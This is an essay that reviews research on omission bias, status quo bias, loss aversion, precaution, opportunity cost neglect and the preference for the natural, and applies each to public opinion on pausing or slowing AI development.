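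Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman combined 49 results from 21 samples in a meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022). The average omission bias effect was *g* = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be anything from very small to nearly large. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame. Some checks suggested that journals were more likely to publish studies that found an effect, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

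The estimate is also uncertain. An earlier poster on the same project, Yeung, Yay and Feldman's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, reported an average of 0.80 and attributed about 94% of the variation between results to real differences between studies rather than chance. Even 0.45 may be too high for questions about pausing AI, because people answering them are making a decision rather than judging someone's character.

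### Causation, responsibility and regret

Many people judge omissions more leniently because they don't think of them as causes. Among the students who judged John's recommendation worse and explained their view of causation clearly, 22 of 26 said they judged him more harshly because he played a larger part in causing the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing. Among those who judged the endings equally, only 5 of 15 saw a difference in causation. An omission usually leaves something else to blame, such as Lendl's own choice or the flu. The experiment with the failing vaccine fits this explanation, since the parent acts by vaccinating but the flu causes the death.

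A related explanation is that people feel more responsible for harm they cause by acting. One subject who preferred not to treat the infection conceded that treatment was slightly safer, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred." In *The omission strategy* (2011), Peter DeScioli, John Christner and Robert Kurzban propose that people choose omissions because others condemn acts more harshly. If so, an official who expects public criticism has more reason to avoid acting than a voter in a secret ballot. But some jobs carry a duty to act, so people may blame a lifeguard for failing to raise the alarm when they would forgive a passer-by. Ritov and Baron report that the bias can reverse when the decision maker holds a position of responsibility.

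People may also avoid acting because they expect to regret action more than inaction. In 1994, Baron and Ritov told 62 students about two investors who each made 6,000 shekels when they could have made 10,000. One had switched shares, and the other had considered switching but stayed put. Most of the students (68%) thought the investor who stayed put would feel better. When both investors instead got the better of the two possible results, 58% thought the one who switched would feel better.

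Regret explains the moral stories less well. In the 2020 replication, participants expected the person who stayed silent to feel slightly more regret than the person who acted. Jamison and colleagues suggest that participants may have imagined John regretting that he hadn't done more to win.

### Do the vaccine studies show a bias?

In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) argue that the vaccine research does not demonstrate a general reluctance to vaccinate, and that such a reluctance, if it existed, would not necessarily be a bias. The word "omission" is also awkward here, because a parent who considers a vaccine and declines it has made a decision.

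Connolly and Reb asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate a child if the disease and the vaccine carried balanced risks. Someone with omission bias would refuse, while someone who cared only about the risk to the child would be indifferent. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. Their choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, which led some to accept the vaccine and others to refuse it. Few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices.

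They also think that the earlier method made people look more opposed to vaccines than they were, because it asked them to compare tiny probabilities. A confused subject who stopped ticking near the middle of the scale would look like one with a moderate omission bias. This is a fair criticism of the average of 5.5, but it does not explain why the same people, on the same scale, accepted more deaths when the vaccine failed to prevent them than when it caused them.

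*No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* (Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani, 2020) looked for the bias in how severe symptoms seem. The study asked 202 women to imagine having a sick one-year-old. One group imagined that the child was suffering from the side effects of a vaccine, and the other that they had declined the vaccine and the child had caught the disease. Both groups rated the severity of the same 24 symptoms, including vomiting and earache. The average ratings were almost identical, and neither group remembered the symptoms better.

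This is good evidence that people don't think an earache is worse when a vaccine caused it, but weak evidence about how they decide whether to vaccinate. A parent can consider two earaches equally painful and still feel worse about having caused one of them. Jiménez and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a small or medium effect, and that the women might have answered differently if they had made the choice themselves.

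In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) answered the critics with new data. Using methods they considered appropriate, they found omission bias again. They also found a small preference for whatever is normal, but it could not explain the bias. They concluded that omission bias depends largely on the difference between direct and indirect causation, rather than on action and inaction as such. Some subjects had the opposite bias and favoured acting. Baron and Ritov argue that omission bias matters even if only a substantial minority shows it, which seems right for anything decided by a close vote.

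Outside the laboratory, Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021) found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and trusted medical providers less. But parents who already distrusted doctors may have been more inclined to excuse inaction, so the study cannot show whether the bias or the distrust came first.

### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make a fatal mistake by approving a drug that kills people or by delaying one that would have saved lives. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the agency fears the first mistake too much, partly because it wants to avoid blame. The family of a patient killed by an approved drug may learn what happened and sue, but it is usually impossible to identify the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

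Viscusi and Zeckhauser express this fear as a weight. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* through its benefits and lowers it by *r* through its side effects. A patient who only wants to live should take the drug whenever *i* is greater than *r*. Someone who thinks that a death caused by the drug is *w* times as bad as a death from the disease will take it only if *i* is greater than *w* × *r*. With *w* = 1.5, a drug that has a 15% chance of saving the patient and a 10% chance of killing them is only just acceptable, because

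0.15 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.

But it would raise the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. By the same reasoning, Ritov and Baron's reluctant subjects gave a death from the vaccine about twice the weight of a death from the flu, since they would accept at most 5 deaths from the vaccine to prevent 10 from the flu.

Zeckhauser and his wife once faced this choice. She had stage 3 breast cancer, and her doctors were reluctant to perform a bone marrow transplant that had a 4% chance of killing her. When the couple pressed them, the doctors guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Treating a death caused by the transplant as more than 2.5 times as bad as a death it could have prevented would have ruled it out. She had the transplant and recovered.

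The evidence about the FDA itself is less exact. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point to drugs that other countries approved first, such as the cancer drug oxaliplatin, which at least 29 countries had approved before the United States did in 2002. They admit that outsiders cannot easily observe how the agency balances safety against benefit, so the weight of 1.5 is only illustrative. A late approval can also have other causes, such as a shortage of reviewers.

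The FDA has also become faster. Its median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, after a 1992 law let it charge companies fees and set goals for review times. Patients can also make the harm from delay harder to ignore. In October 1988, activists demanding AIDS drugs held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs.

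An AI regulator with the same fear of acting could slow AI down or speed it up, depending on whether companies needed its approval first. A drug company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so an official who does nothing delays the drug. Under the law that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026, the government could block dangerous training or releases. If companies could go ahead unless an official stepped in, an official who did nothing would let the model through. A rule that required a licence for every powerful model would work more like drug approval and push a timid regulator towards delay.

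Viscusi and Zeckhauser also argue that regulators should be more willing to try drugs with uncertain risks, because doctors can learn from early patients and stop using a drug that turns out badly. Because the argument depends on being able to stop, it would apply to an AI service that a company can switch off, but not to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded or a system that has escaped human control.

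### Is building AI the act, or stopping it?

Voters considering a slowdown can also see either AI companies or the government as the side that acts, because companies could choose not to train more powerful models and the government could choose not to impose a pause.

Suppose a country must choose between continuing AI development and pausing it for two years. If development continues, accidents and attacks involving AI would kill 6,000 people. A pause would prevent all of these deaths, but it would delay new medicines, and 10,000 patients would die waiting for them. A voter, like the reluctant subjects in the vaccine experiment, gives each death caused by an act a weight of 2. The table shows how bad each option seems to her, in weighted deaths.

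| What she regards as the act | Continue | Pause | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (all deaths count equally) | 6,000 | 10,000 | Continue |
| Companies building AI | 12,000 | 10,000 | Pause |
| The government stopping them | 6,000 | 20,000 | Continue |

If she thinks of building AI as the act, her bias leads her to choose the pause, which kills 4,000 more people. If she thinks of government intervention as the act, she lets development continue, which minimises deaths, but she is more confident in that choice than she should be. Suppose the numbers were reversed, so that continuing would kill 10,000 people and pausing 6,000. If she thinks of government intervention as the act, she counts the pause's 6,000 deaths as 12,000 and wrongly lets development continue. If she thinks of building AI as the act, she correctly chooses the pause.

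A voter who changes her mind in this way is inconsistent if the facts are the same and only the description has changed. This is true even if she rejects Ritov and Baron's standard and sincerely believes that killing is worse than letting die.

Each side of the debate can choose the description that helps it. A supporter of a pause can say that companies are gambling with everyone's lives, and an opponent can say that the government is keeping medicines from the sick. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey used both descriptions. One statement was about what companies should not build, while the ban would make building "illegal".

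A vote on a pause is a vote on whether to pass a law, so it might seem that the government must be the one acting. Ritov and Baron's subjects were about as reluctant to support a vaccination law as to vaccinate their own child. By analogy, voters would worry more about the patients a pause would harm than about the people it would protect, and omission bias would work against slowing AI.

However, omission bias could favour a slowdown even when the government does the slowing, if perceived causation matters more than action, as Baron and Ritov concluded in 2004. Patients who die waiting for a medicine die of cancer or heart disease, much as the children whose vaccine failed died of flu. Voters may therefore not think the pause killed them, even though the government acted. An attack with a weapon that AI helped to design looks more like harm that the technology caused.

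This second prediction has somewhat better support, because the experiment with the failing vaccine separated acting from causing the death. But deaths involving AI can also have other apparent causes. For example, if a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan an attack, most people will blame the terrorist first.

Ritov and Baron's case for calling the preference a bias is also weaker for AI than for vaccines. Their argument depends on everyone facing both risks and therefore choosing the option with fewer deaths. A sick 80-year-old may have much to gain from faster medical research, while a healthy child may have more to lose from a disaster decades from now. The two could reasonably disagree about a pause that minimised total deaths.

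A survey experiment could show which way the bias works. All respondents would read the same forecast of deaths with and without a pause, and the same statement that companies are developing AI today. A random third would read that development will continue unless the government orders a pause. Another third would read that it will stop next month unless the government permits it to continue. The rest would read that the government must sign an order either to continue or to pause, so neither option counts as doing nothing.

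If people prefer inaction, support for the pause should be lowest in the first group and highest in the second. The third group helps to separate omission bias from status quo bias, which is a preference for an option because it is already in place. Development is under way in the first and third versions, but the government can continue it by doing nothing only in the first.

The researchers could test the role of causation by changing how patients die under the pause. Some respondents would read that patients die waiting for a medicine that nobody has discovered yet. Others would read that the pause switches off software that hospitals already use to find tumours, and the same number of patients die because doctors miss their cancers. If causation drives the bias, the second group should support the pause less, because the government would seem more directly responsible for the deaths.

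## Status quo bias, loss aversion and the overlooked costs of delay

Status quo bias is the preference for an option because it is the existing state of affairs. It often looks like omission bias, the preference for inaction, because people can usually keep what they have by doing nothing. The two biases lead to different choices when keeping something requires action. If a magazine subscription lapses unless the reader renews it, status quo bias would lead the reader to renew, while omission bias would lead them to let it lapse.

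The status quo in AI could mean either the current rapid pace of development or a society that AI has only begun to change. People cannot preserve both, because continued rapid development would change that society further.

### The road safety budget

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser ran the first controlled experiments on status quo bias in 1988. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) describes the original study and repeats part of it. In one question, participants divided a safety commission's budget between research on safer cars and safer highways. Some saw four plain options, such as 70% for cars and 30% for highways. Others read that the commission currently spent 70% on cars, and they chose among the same four budgets by keeping that split or making one of three changes. Other versions presented a different split as the current one.

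Someone who cares only about how the commission spends the money should choose the same split in every version. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked six questions of this kind, with 24 options in all. Participants chose 17 of those options most often when the option was the status quo, less often when no option was, and least often when a different option was.

The original samples were small, so Xiao and colleagues put four of the questions to larger groups of Americans online. A group of 311 answered two of them, and a year later another 316 people answered all four. The bias appeared again in the questions about the safety budget, investments and a choice between jobs at different colleges. It was strongest for the budget, where the odds of choosing a given split were at least 2.47 times as high when it was the current one as when it was a change. An effect of that size would raise an option's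 share from 25% to about 45%.

The fourth question was about the colour of a car that the participant had already ordered, and the replication found little or no bias there. Xiao and colleagues suggest that changing the colour costs nothing and has a predictable result, whereas a new job means moving house and might turn out badly. If so, some of what looks like status quo bias is a reasonable wish to avoid the costs and risks of change. Participants might also have assumed that the safety commission had good reasons for its current split. The experiments clearly show that calling an option the status quo changes people's choices, but they are weaker evidence that those people are making a mistake.

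Status quo bias is hard to separate from omission bias outside the laboratory. When drivers in Pennsylvania could pay less for car insurance by giving up part of their right to sue, 75% kept the full right. Drivers in New Jersey started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, but only 20% did. Most drivers in both states kept what they had by doing nothing, so either bias could explain their choices. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord mention in *The Reversal Test* (2006) that omission bias may account for some findings first attributed to status quo bias. Xiao and colleagues cite some evidence that the two biases operate independently.

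### Today's pace and today's society

Bostrom and Ord point out that "the status quo" can mean either how things are now or what will happen if nobody intervenes. For most policies these are nearly the same. If a city leaves its parking rules alone, parking next year will be much like parking now. But if a government leaves AI policy alone, companies will keep building more capable systems, and work, schools and medicine may change a great deal.

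Status quo bias can increase or reduce support for slowing AI development, depending on what people treat as the status quo. People who start from today's policy will see a pause as a change that needs special justification, while those who start from today's society will see AI development as the change and will want to slow it.

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. It is one of the main explanations of status quo bias, because any change brings some losses. Suppose a woman expects AI to bring her gains that she values at 150, including better medical care, and losses that she values at 100, including her job. On balance she would be better off by 50. If she gives losses twice the weight of gains, AI seems to make her worse off:

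150 − (2 × 100) = −50.

She would therefore want to slow AI down. But suppose she already counts on the better medical care, because her doctor has told her that AI will soon provide a treatment for her illness. She now judges a pause by comparison with the future she expects. The pause would take away the 150 and let her keep the 100:

100 − (2 × 150) = −200.

So she strongly opposes the pause, even though her gains and losses from AI haven't changed. If more people come to rely on AI or expect benefits from it, loss aversion may lead them to support speeding it up rather than slowing it down.

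People could treat either the current pace of AI development or today's society as the status quo. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, only 27% thought the pace of AI was about right, while 64% called it too fast. This suggests that few people favor the current pace just because it is current, but it doesn't show that those who called it too fast were trying to protect today's society. They may have been thinking about the risks.

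Researchers could copy the road safety experiment to find out. They could describe an imaginary country that must choose one of four speeds for AI development, and tell each randomly assigned group that a different speed is the current one. If people favour whichever speed is current, the status quo of policy matters to them. To test whether the status quo of outcomes matters, researchers could keep the speeds the same and vary how much AI has already changed the country.

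### Precaution against every option

Many supporters of a slowdown argue that nobody should build powerful AI until developers show that it is safe. This resembles the precautionary principle in environmental law. In the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists endorsed a strong version of the principle, saying that those who propose a risky activity should bear the burden of proof, even if science has not fully established the harm.

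In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle gives no direction, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Every option creates some risk to health or the environment, so anyone who refuses even unproven risks must refuse every option. Continuing to develop AI risks a catastrophe. A pause risks the lives of patients who need new medicines, and nobody can prove that it would not also drive development into secret military projects. Light regulation carries some of both dangers.

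Sunstein thinks many people find the precautionary principle useful, even if it forbids everything, because they see only some of the risks. Loss aversion makes them notice what they might lose from a new technology and overlook what they might gain. The availability heuristic makes them worry about plane crashes but think little about heat waves. They often focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. They also forget that regulation has side effects, a mistake he calls "system neglect". A belief that nature is benign can strengthen all these tendencies.

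Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, uses this explanation to argue against Sunstein. If biases stop people from seeing some risks, those people can apply the precautionary principle without becoming paralysed. The same biases also distort cost-benefit analysis, which Sunstein prefers. To show that cost-benefit analysis is better, Sunstein would have to show that biased people make better decisions with it, and Clarke says that Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* does not do so.

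Two hypothetical officials could both apply a strong precautionary principle to AI and give opposite orders. The first, who has read a great deal about AI escaping human control, orders a pause. The second, who used to run a cancer hospital, forbids any pause because nobody has proved that a delay would be safe for patients. Neither is paralysed, so Clarke is right that biased people can use the principle. But the principle did not help them decide, and their orders differ because they overlooked different risks.

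If a colleague then tells each official about the risk he missed, strong precaution forbids both pausing and going ahead, so neither official can choose. An official who weighs costs against benefits could add the missed risk and might still reach a decision. This favours Sunstein's method, but only if the official can estimate the size of that risk. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone differ enormously, so a frightened official could choose a high figure and a hopeful one a low figure, and each could present the result as analysis. Clarke's second point is therefore stronger for AI than for a pesticide that scientists can test on animals.

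Weaker forms of precaution escape Sunstein's objection. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A supporter of a pause can accept this and still weigh the pause's benefits against its costs. Clarke himself thinks a more careful argument against the precautionary principle could succeed if it drew on evidence about how far people can correct their biases. Some evidence of this kind exists for the tendency to overlook costs.

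### Patients nobody can name

Opportunity cost neglect is the tendency to overlook what one gives up by choosing an option. In 2009 Shane Frederick and colleagues asked people whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. 75% said they would when the alternative was simply not to buy it, but 55% did when they were also reminded that they could keep the money for other purchases, even though they already knew this.

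*Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments of this type, with 14,005 observations, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.27). This is at most half the effect Frederick's team had found, and it fell to 0.16 without the 2009 experiments.

None of the experiments concerned AI. More than half were about shopping, and nearly all the choices were hypothetical. Only three of the articles dealt with public policy, and their results differ. Reminders made no difference to decisions about rationing particular treatments. They had a moderate effect on decisions about funding a new healthcare programme, and quite a large effect on how severely people wanted to punish criminals.

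If the average effect carried over to AI, and half the public would support a pause without a reminder, about 40% would support it after reading that it delays new medicines. The smaller estimate would put support at about 43%, so in both cases most supporters would not change their minds.

People could easily overlook patients who die because a pause delayed a treatment, since they are as hard to identify as those who die waiting for the FDA to approve a drug. If a pause delays a cancer drug from 2034 to 2035, about as many people die of that cancer in 2034 as in 2033, so there is no rise in deaths to notice. And because the drug did not exist yet, people don't feel that the pause took it away.

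The people a pause would save are as hard to identify as the people it would harm. If an extra year lets researchers find a flaw that would have led to a catastrophe, nobody can point to the lives saved, because the catastrophe never happened. Going ahead also has an opportunity cost, since researchers lose whatever they could have learned by waiting. To correct for bias fairly, a pollster would have to remind people of both costs.

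### When a year's delay would pay

Once both groups of people are in view, we can ask how much safer a delay would have to make us. Consider a delay of one year, with these assumptions:

- It costs one million lives, because new medicines arrive later.
- The catastrophe it might prevent would kill all eight billion people now alive.
- Every life counts equally, whatever the person's age.
- The delay has no other effects, and nobody counts future generations.

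If the delay lowers the chance of the catastrophe by *x*, it saves *x* × 8 billion lives on average. It pays if this is more than one million, which means that *x* must be greater than

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125 percentage points. This is one chance in 8,000. If a year of research would lower the risk from 10% to 9.9%, the delay would save eight million lives on average and cost one million.

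The one million figure is an assumption. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the true figure could be far higher, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them, including ageing. The table shows how the threshold grows as this figure rises.

| Lives lost through a year's delay | Reduction in risk needed to justify it |
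|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.125 percentage points |
| 62 million (everyone who dies in a year) | 0.78 percentage points |

Bostrom rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette. He thinks developing it is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die without it. This is in effect an argument against status quo bias, since it treats society's current condition as fatal rather than safe.

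His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years if it goes well. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would justify a risk of no more than 33%.

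A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the possibility of waiting a few years, so Bostrom then models the best time to launch. He assumes that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch, which corresponds to 40 remaining years on average. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a person who dies during a one-year delay loses an 80% chance of a very long life. The delay therefore lowers each person's chance of a very long life by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 percentage points. An extra year of ordinary life makes up for about 0.07 points of this. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 points, roughly 150 times the threshold in the first example.

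This threshold is too high for short delays. The 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.78% of the world's population each year, less than a third of the 2.5% in the model, because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die next year. With the real death rate, the threshold falls from 1.9 to about 0.55 points, even if superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies.

In the model, launching can also be the best choice when the risk is still high. If research lowers the risk by a tenth each year, the best moment to launch is when it has fallen to about 19%. A fall from 50% to that level would take a little over nine years. If the risk starts at 5%, it is best to launch at once. In later versions, Bostrom allows for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and for research that goes fastest once developers have the finished system to study.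 In these versions, the best strategy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", with a pause of months or a few years just before full deployment.

All these calculations leave out people who do not exist yet. Suppose a year's delay leads to one million deaths but lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 0.005 percentage points. Among eight billion people, that reduction saves 400,000 lives on average, so the delay does more harm than good. But if the catastrophe would also prevent 24 billion people from ever being born, and their lives count equally, the same reduction saves 1.6 million lives on average, which is more than the delay loses.

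If the future could hold trillions of people, whether humanity survives a delay matters far more than how many patients die during it. Waiting a year then makes sense if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity in that year. Even then, some danger from AI may be worth accepting. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

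The mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving future people out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 response, he points out that Bostrom's earlier work was largely about their importance. Bostrom acknowledges the limitation, and says in a note at the top of the online version that he postponed the analysis that includes future people because the text was already too long. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

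Häggström's other objections would remain even if Bostrom counted future people. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population consents. Someone who agrees with him can know exactly how many patients would die because of a delay and still support it, so opportunity cost neglect does not explain that person's view. A supporter of faster development could answer that dying patients have not consented to the delay either, but being denied a possible cure is different from being exposed to a new danger.

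The greatest uncertainty is whether a delay would lower the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful developers, or computing power could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities afterwards. If the pause raised the risk, people would die both from the added danger and from the longer wait for AI's benefits. Someone who thinks this is likely has a reason to oppose the pause that is unrelated to status quo bias.

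### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord developed the reversal test in a debate about making people more intelligent. They noticed that many people who opposed raising human intelligence would also oppose lowering it. People who hold both views must believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because only a few of the many possible levels can have this property. The test is to ask them why the present level is one of those few. If they can't explain, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

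The view of AI that most needs explaining is that its pace is about right. People who want AI to develop neither faster nor slower need a reason to think today's speed is the best. The danger of going too fast and the waste of going too slow show only that there is a best speed somewhere. Nobody chose the present speed for the public's benefit, since it results largely from competition between companies. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about evolution, which favours traits that help people to have descendants, whether or not those traits make their lives better.

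People may have reasons other than status quo bias for preferring the current pace. Changing the pace might itself be disruptive, for example if hospitals have planned for new systems that would then arrive late. Also, few people who tell a pollster that the pace is about right mean it is exactly right. They may think the best speed is somewhere between half and double the present one. Bostrom and Ord accept that the reversal test is less decisive for large changes, since a wide range is more likely to contain the best value.

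People who want AI to slow down pass this test because they do not claim that today's speed is the best. They may still be wrong about the risks, and their attachment to today's society could also bias them toward the status quo. We can check for this bias by applying the test to how capable AI is rather than how fast it improves.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey asked about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. A supporter of the ban who would not give up today's systems must explain why AI should stop at this level. She could say that people have lived with today's systems and know roughly what they do, while a stronger one might cause irreversible harm. Bostrom and Ord allow this kind of answer if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. They would not accept uncertainty alone, because surprises can also be good.

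They also have a second test, for people who answer that any change would be too costly or risky. Imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly cancel the effect. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent unless somebody puts it back. Hardly anyone would want to do that. So it seems higher intelligence was worth having all along, and the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

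The same test works for someone who opposes any change in the pace of AI. Suppose AI begins to do much of the research on its own successors and is about to double the pace. Would he support a rule that offset the increase and kept the pace at today's level? If so, suppose the acceleration ends a few years later, so that the rule now holds AI to half of today's pace. If he would keep the rule, he has a reason to support a slowdown today. If he would repeal it, he may think that today's pace is best, but he still has to explain why.

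A supporter of faster AI can run the test the other way. Suppose a shortage of computer chips threatens to halve the pace of AI development, and the government pays for new factories to make up the difference. If he would want to keep the factories running after the shortage ends, he has a reason to build them now.

*The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe. It is difficult to apply to AI because it needs a single quantity that can go up or down, and "the pace of AI" combines several. A doctor may want faster progress in software that finds tumours, slower progress towards superintelligence and no change in the chatbots her children use for homework. If a pollster asked her about AI as a whole, she might say that the pace was about right, but she would need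 to defend only her opinion about the chatbots against the reversal test, since it is the only one that favours the status quo.

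## Preference for the natural, and moral opposition to AI

A person can object to an AI judge even if she believes it would reach the same verdicts as a human one. Status quo bias might explain this, since judges have always been human. So might the naturalness preference, the tendency to favour what seems natural over what seems artificial for reasons other than its effects. Someone who avoids artificial sweeteners for fear of cancer isn't showing this preference, because she is worried about an effect. To measure the preference, researchers have to compare natural and artificial things with identical effects. They have done this with food, water and medicine, but not with AI.

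### Identical but less natural

In 2004 Paul Rozin and colleagues reported two studies of the preference for natural foods and medicines, one with undergraduates and one with a representative group of American adults. Many participants preferred the natural versions, and they often said that natural food was healthier. When asked to assume that the artificial food was just as healthy, or the artificial medicine just as effective, the great majority of those who had preferred the natural version kept to their choice. A majority did so even when told that the two versions were chemically identical.

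If these people believed the researchers, health cannot have been their only reason, but some may not have believed them. People tend to think a natural vitamin is safer than a synthetic one even when researchers describe the two as chemically identical, and some may doubt that the two could ever be the same. Those people are mistaken about vitamins or distrust researchers, rather than preferring natural things regardless of their effects.

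Rozin then studied what makes a thing seem less natural. In a 2006 study, 196 people at Philadelphia's main railway station rated how natural and how acceptable they found either water or tomato paste, on scales from 0 to 100. Spring water scored about 30 points lower for naturalness when someone had added minerals and then removed them, although it was the same water. Tomato paste lost about 20 points when someone had added sugar and removed it. Acceptability fell less, by 5 to 8 points for the water and about 15 for the paste, so people can find something much less natural and still be willing to drink it.

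The kind of human interference also affects how natural something seems. Rozin had found earlier that people consider a cocker spaniel only slightly less natural than a wolf, despite thousands of years of breeding, but consider an animal far less natural if a single gene has been inserted. If people judge AI the same way, they may care more about how something was made than about what it is. A poem could seem worse because a machine wrote it, even if a person might have written the same words.

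It is uncertain how far these results extend beyond the body. *Challenging the Biomimetic Promise* points out that most of the research concerns products that people swallow or put on their skin. But some evidence suggests that people would rather be injured by lightning than suffer the same injury from a fallen power line. And in an experiment described in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, students were more likely to think it wrong to improve one's thinking with an artificial substance than with a herbal one.

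The lightning result suggests how the preference for the natural could raise support for slowing AI. A patient who dies of cancer while a pause delays a new drug dies of a natural cause, but a person killed in an accident involving AI does not. A voter who minds the death involving AI more will favour the pause more than the numbers of deaths would justify, though nobody has tested this.

The closest AI comparison is between a machine and a person. Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024), in *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 578 people to judge a task such as diagnosing cancer. Participants thought it less morally acceptable to use AI for the task than to employ a human. But they did not distinguish between AI and an ordinary computer program, so their objection was not specific to AI. They may also have preferred a human for reasons other than naturalness,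 such as that a human doctor earns a living from the work and can answer for her mistakes.

### Playing God

People sometimes condemn a technology by saying that scientists are playing God. *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) reports seven studies of this objection. In the first, 82 Americans rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning humans, involved taking on the role of a higher power. Another 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. The more a procedure seemed like playing God to the first group, the less acceptable it tended to be to the second (correlation of −0.50). Nobody gave both ratings, so a wish to appear consistent cannot explain the result.

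One of the later studies included drones that fire missiles at enemy targets on their own, a case close to AI. Among 365 people, those who thought the drones involved playing God found them less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.25. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms and −0.43 for childhood vaccines. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's moral ratings, so most of the disagreement about drones had other sources. Religious belief did not explain the pattern for any of these technologies.

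New methods seem more like playing God than old ones. Waytz and Young described an established scientific procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. The 494 participants rated the new procedure as slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.32). This could be reasonable, since a new method may have undiscovered dangers. But general caution about novelty doesn't fit the next study, which also compared two ways of sentencing drug offenders, because participants found the newer one more acceptable. That result is also evidence against status quo bias being the whole explanation.

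If novelty contributes to the unease, familiarity should reduce it. In the last study, some participants wrote about a time when they or someone they knew had played God, while others wrote about cooking a meal. Examples of playing God included giving birth, running a small business and deciding which garden bugs to kill. Those who wrote about playing God rated the 19 scientific procedures as more acceptable than the cooking group did, by a little under a quarter of a point out of seven (*d* = 0.20). By analogy, unease about AI might fade as people get used to it.

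### Opposed whatever the consequences

Consequence insensitivity means holding to a judgement about something even if it proved safe and beneficial. Scott, Inbar and Rozin measured it in a 2013 survey of Americans, reported in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016). Participants said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They also said whether the amount of genetic engineering mattered, and whether it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it.

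Of the 803 people who answered consistently, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering, and 366 of those opponents (71%) wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. Scott and colleagues call these 366 people absolutists. They felt more disgust than other opponents at the thought of someone eating modified food, averaged over tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk (*d* = 0.53). In a separate pilot experiment, 35% of participants who answered before rating ten arguments in favour of modified food were absolutists, compared with 29% of those who answered afterwards. The difference could easily be due to chance, but an experiment with about 340 people would usually have missed a real effect of that size.

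Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the survey and concluded that the respondents classed as absolutists were not absolutists. Their support for regulation depended heavily on how risky they thought modified food was, and hardly on disgust. Gray and Schein give the example of asking whether child prostitution should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits. People would say yes, but because of the harm to children. The question requires people to imagine benefits that they do not believe are possible.

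The original team replied that absolutists can see plenty of harm in a practice, but are defined by their refusal to trade that harm against benefits. The team also disputed Gray and Schein's claim that perceived harm mattered 30 times as much as disgust. The two overlap, and when the team divided the overlap between them, perceived risk explained about four times as much of the support for regulation as disgust did across the whole sample.

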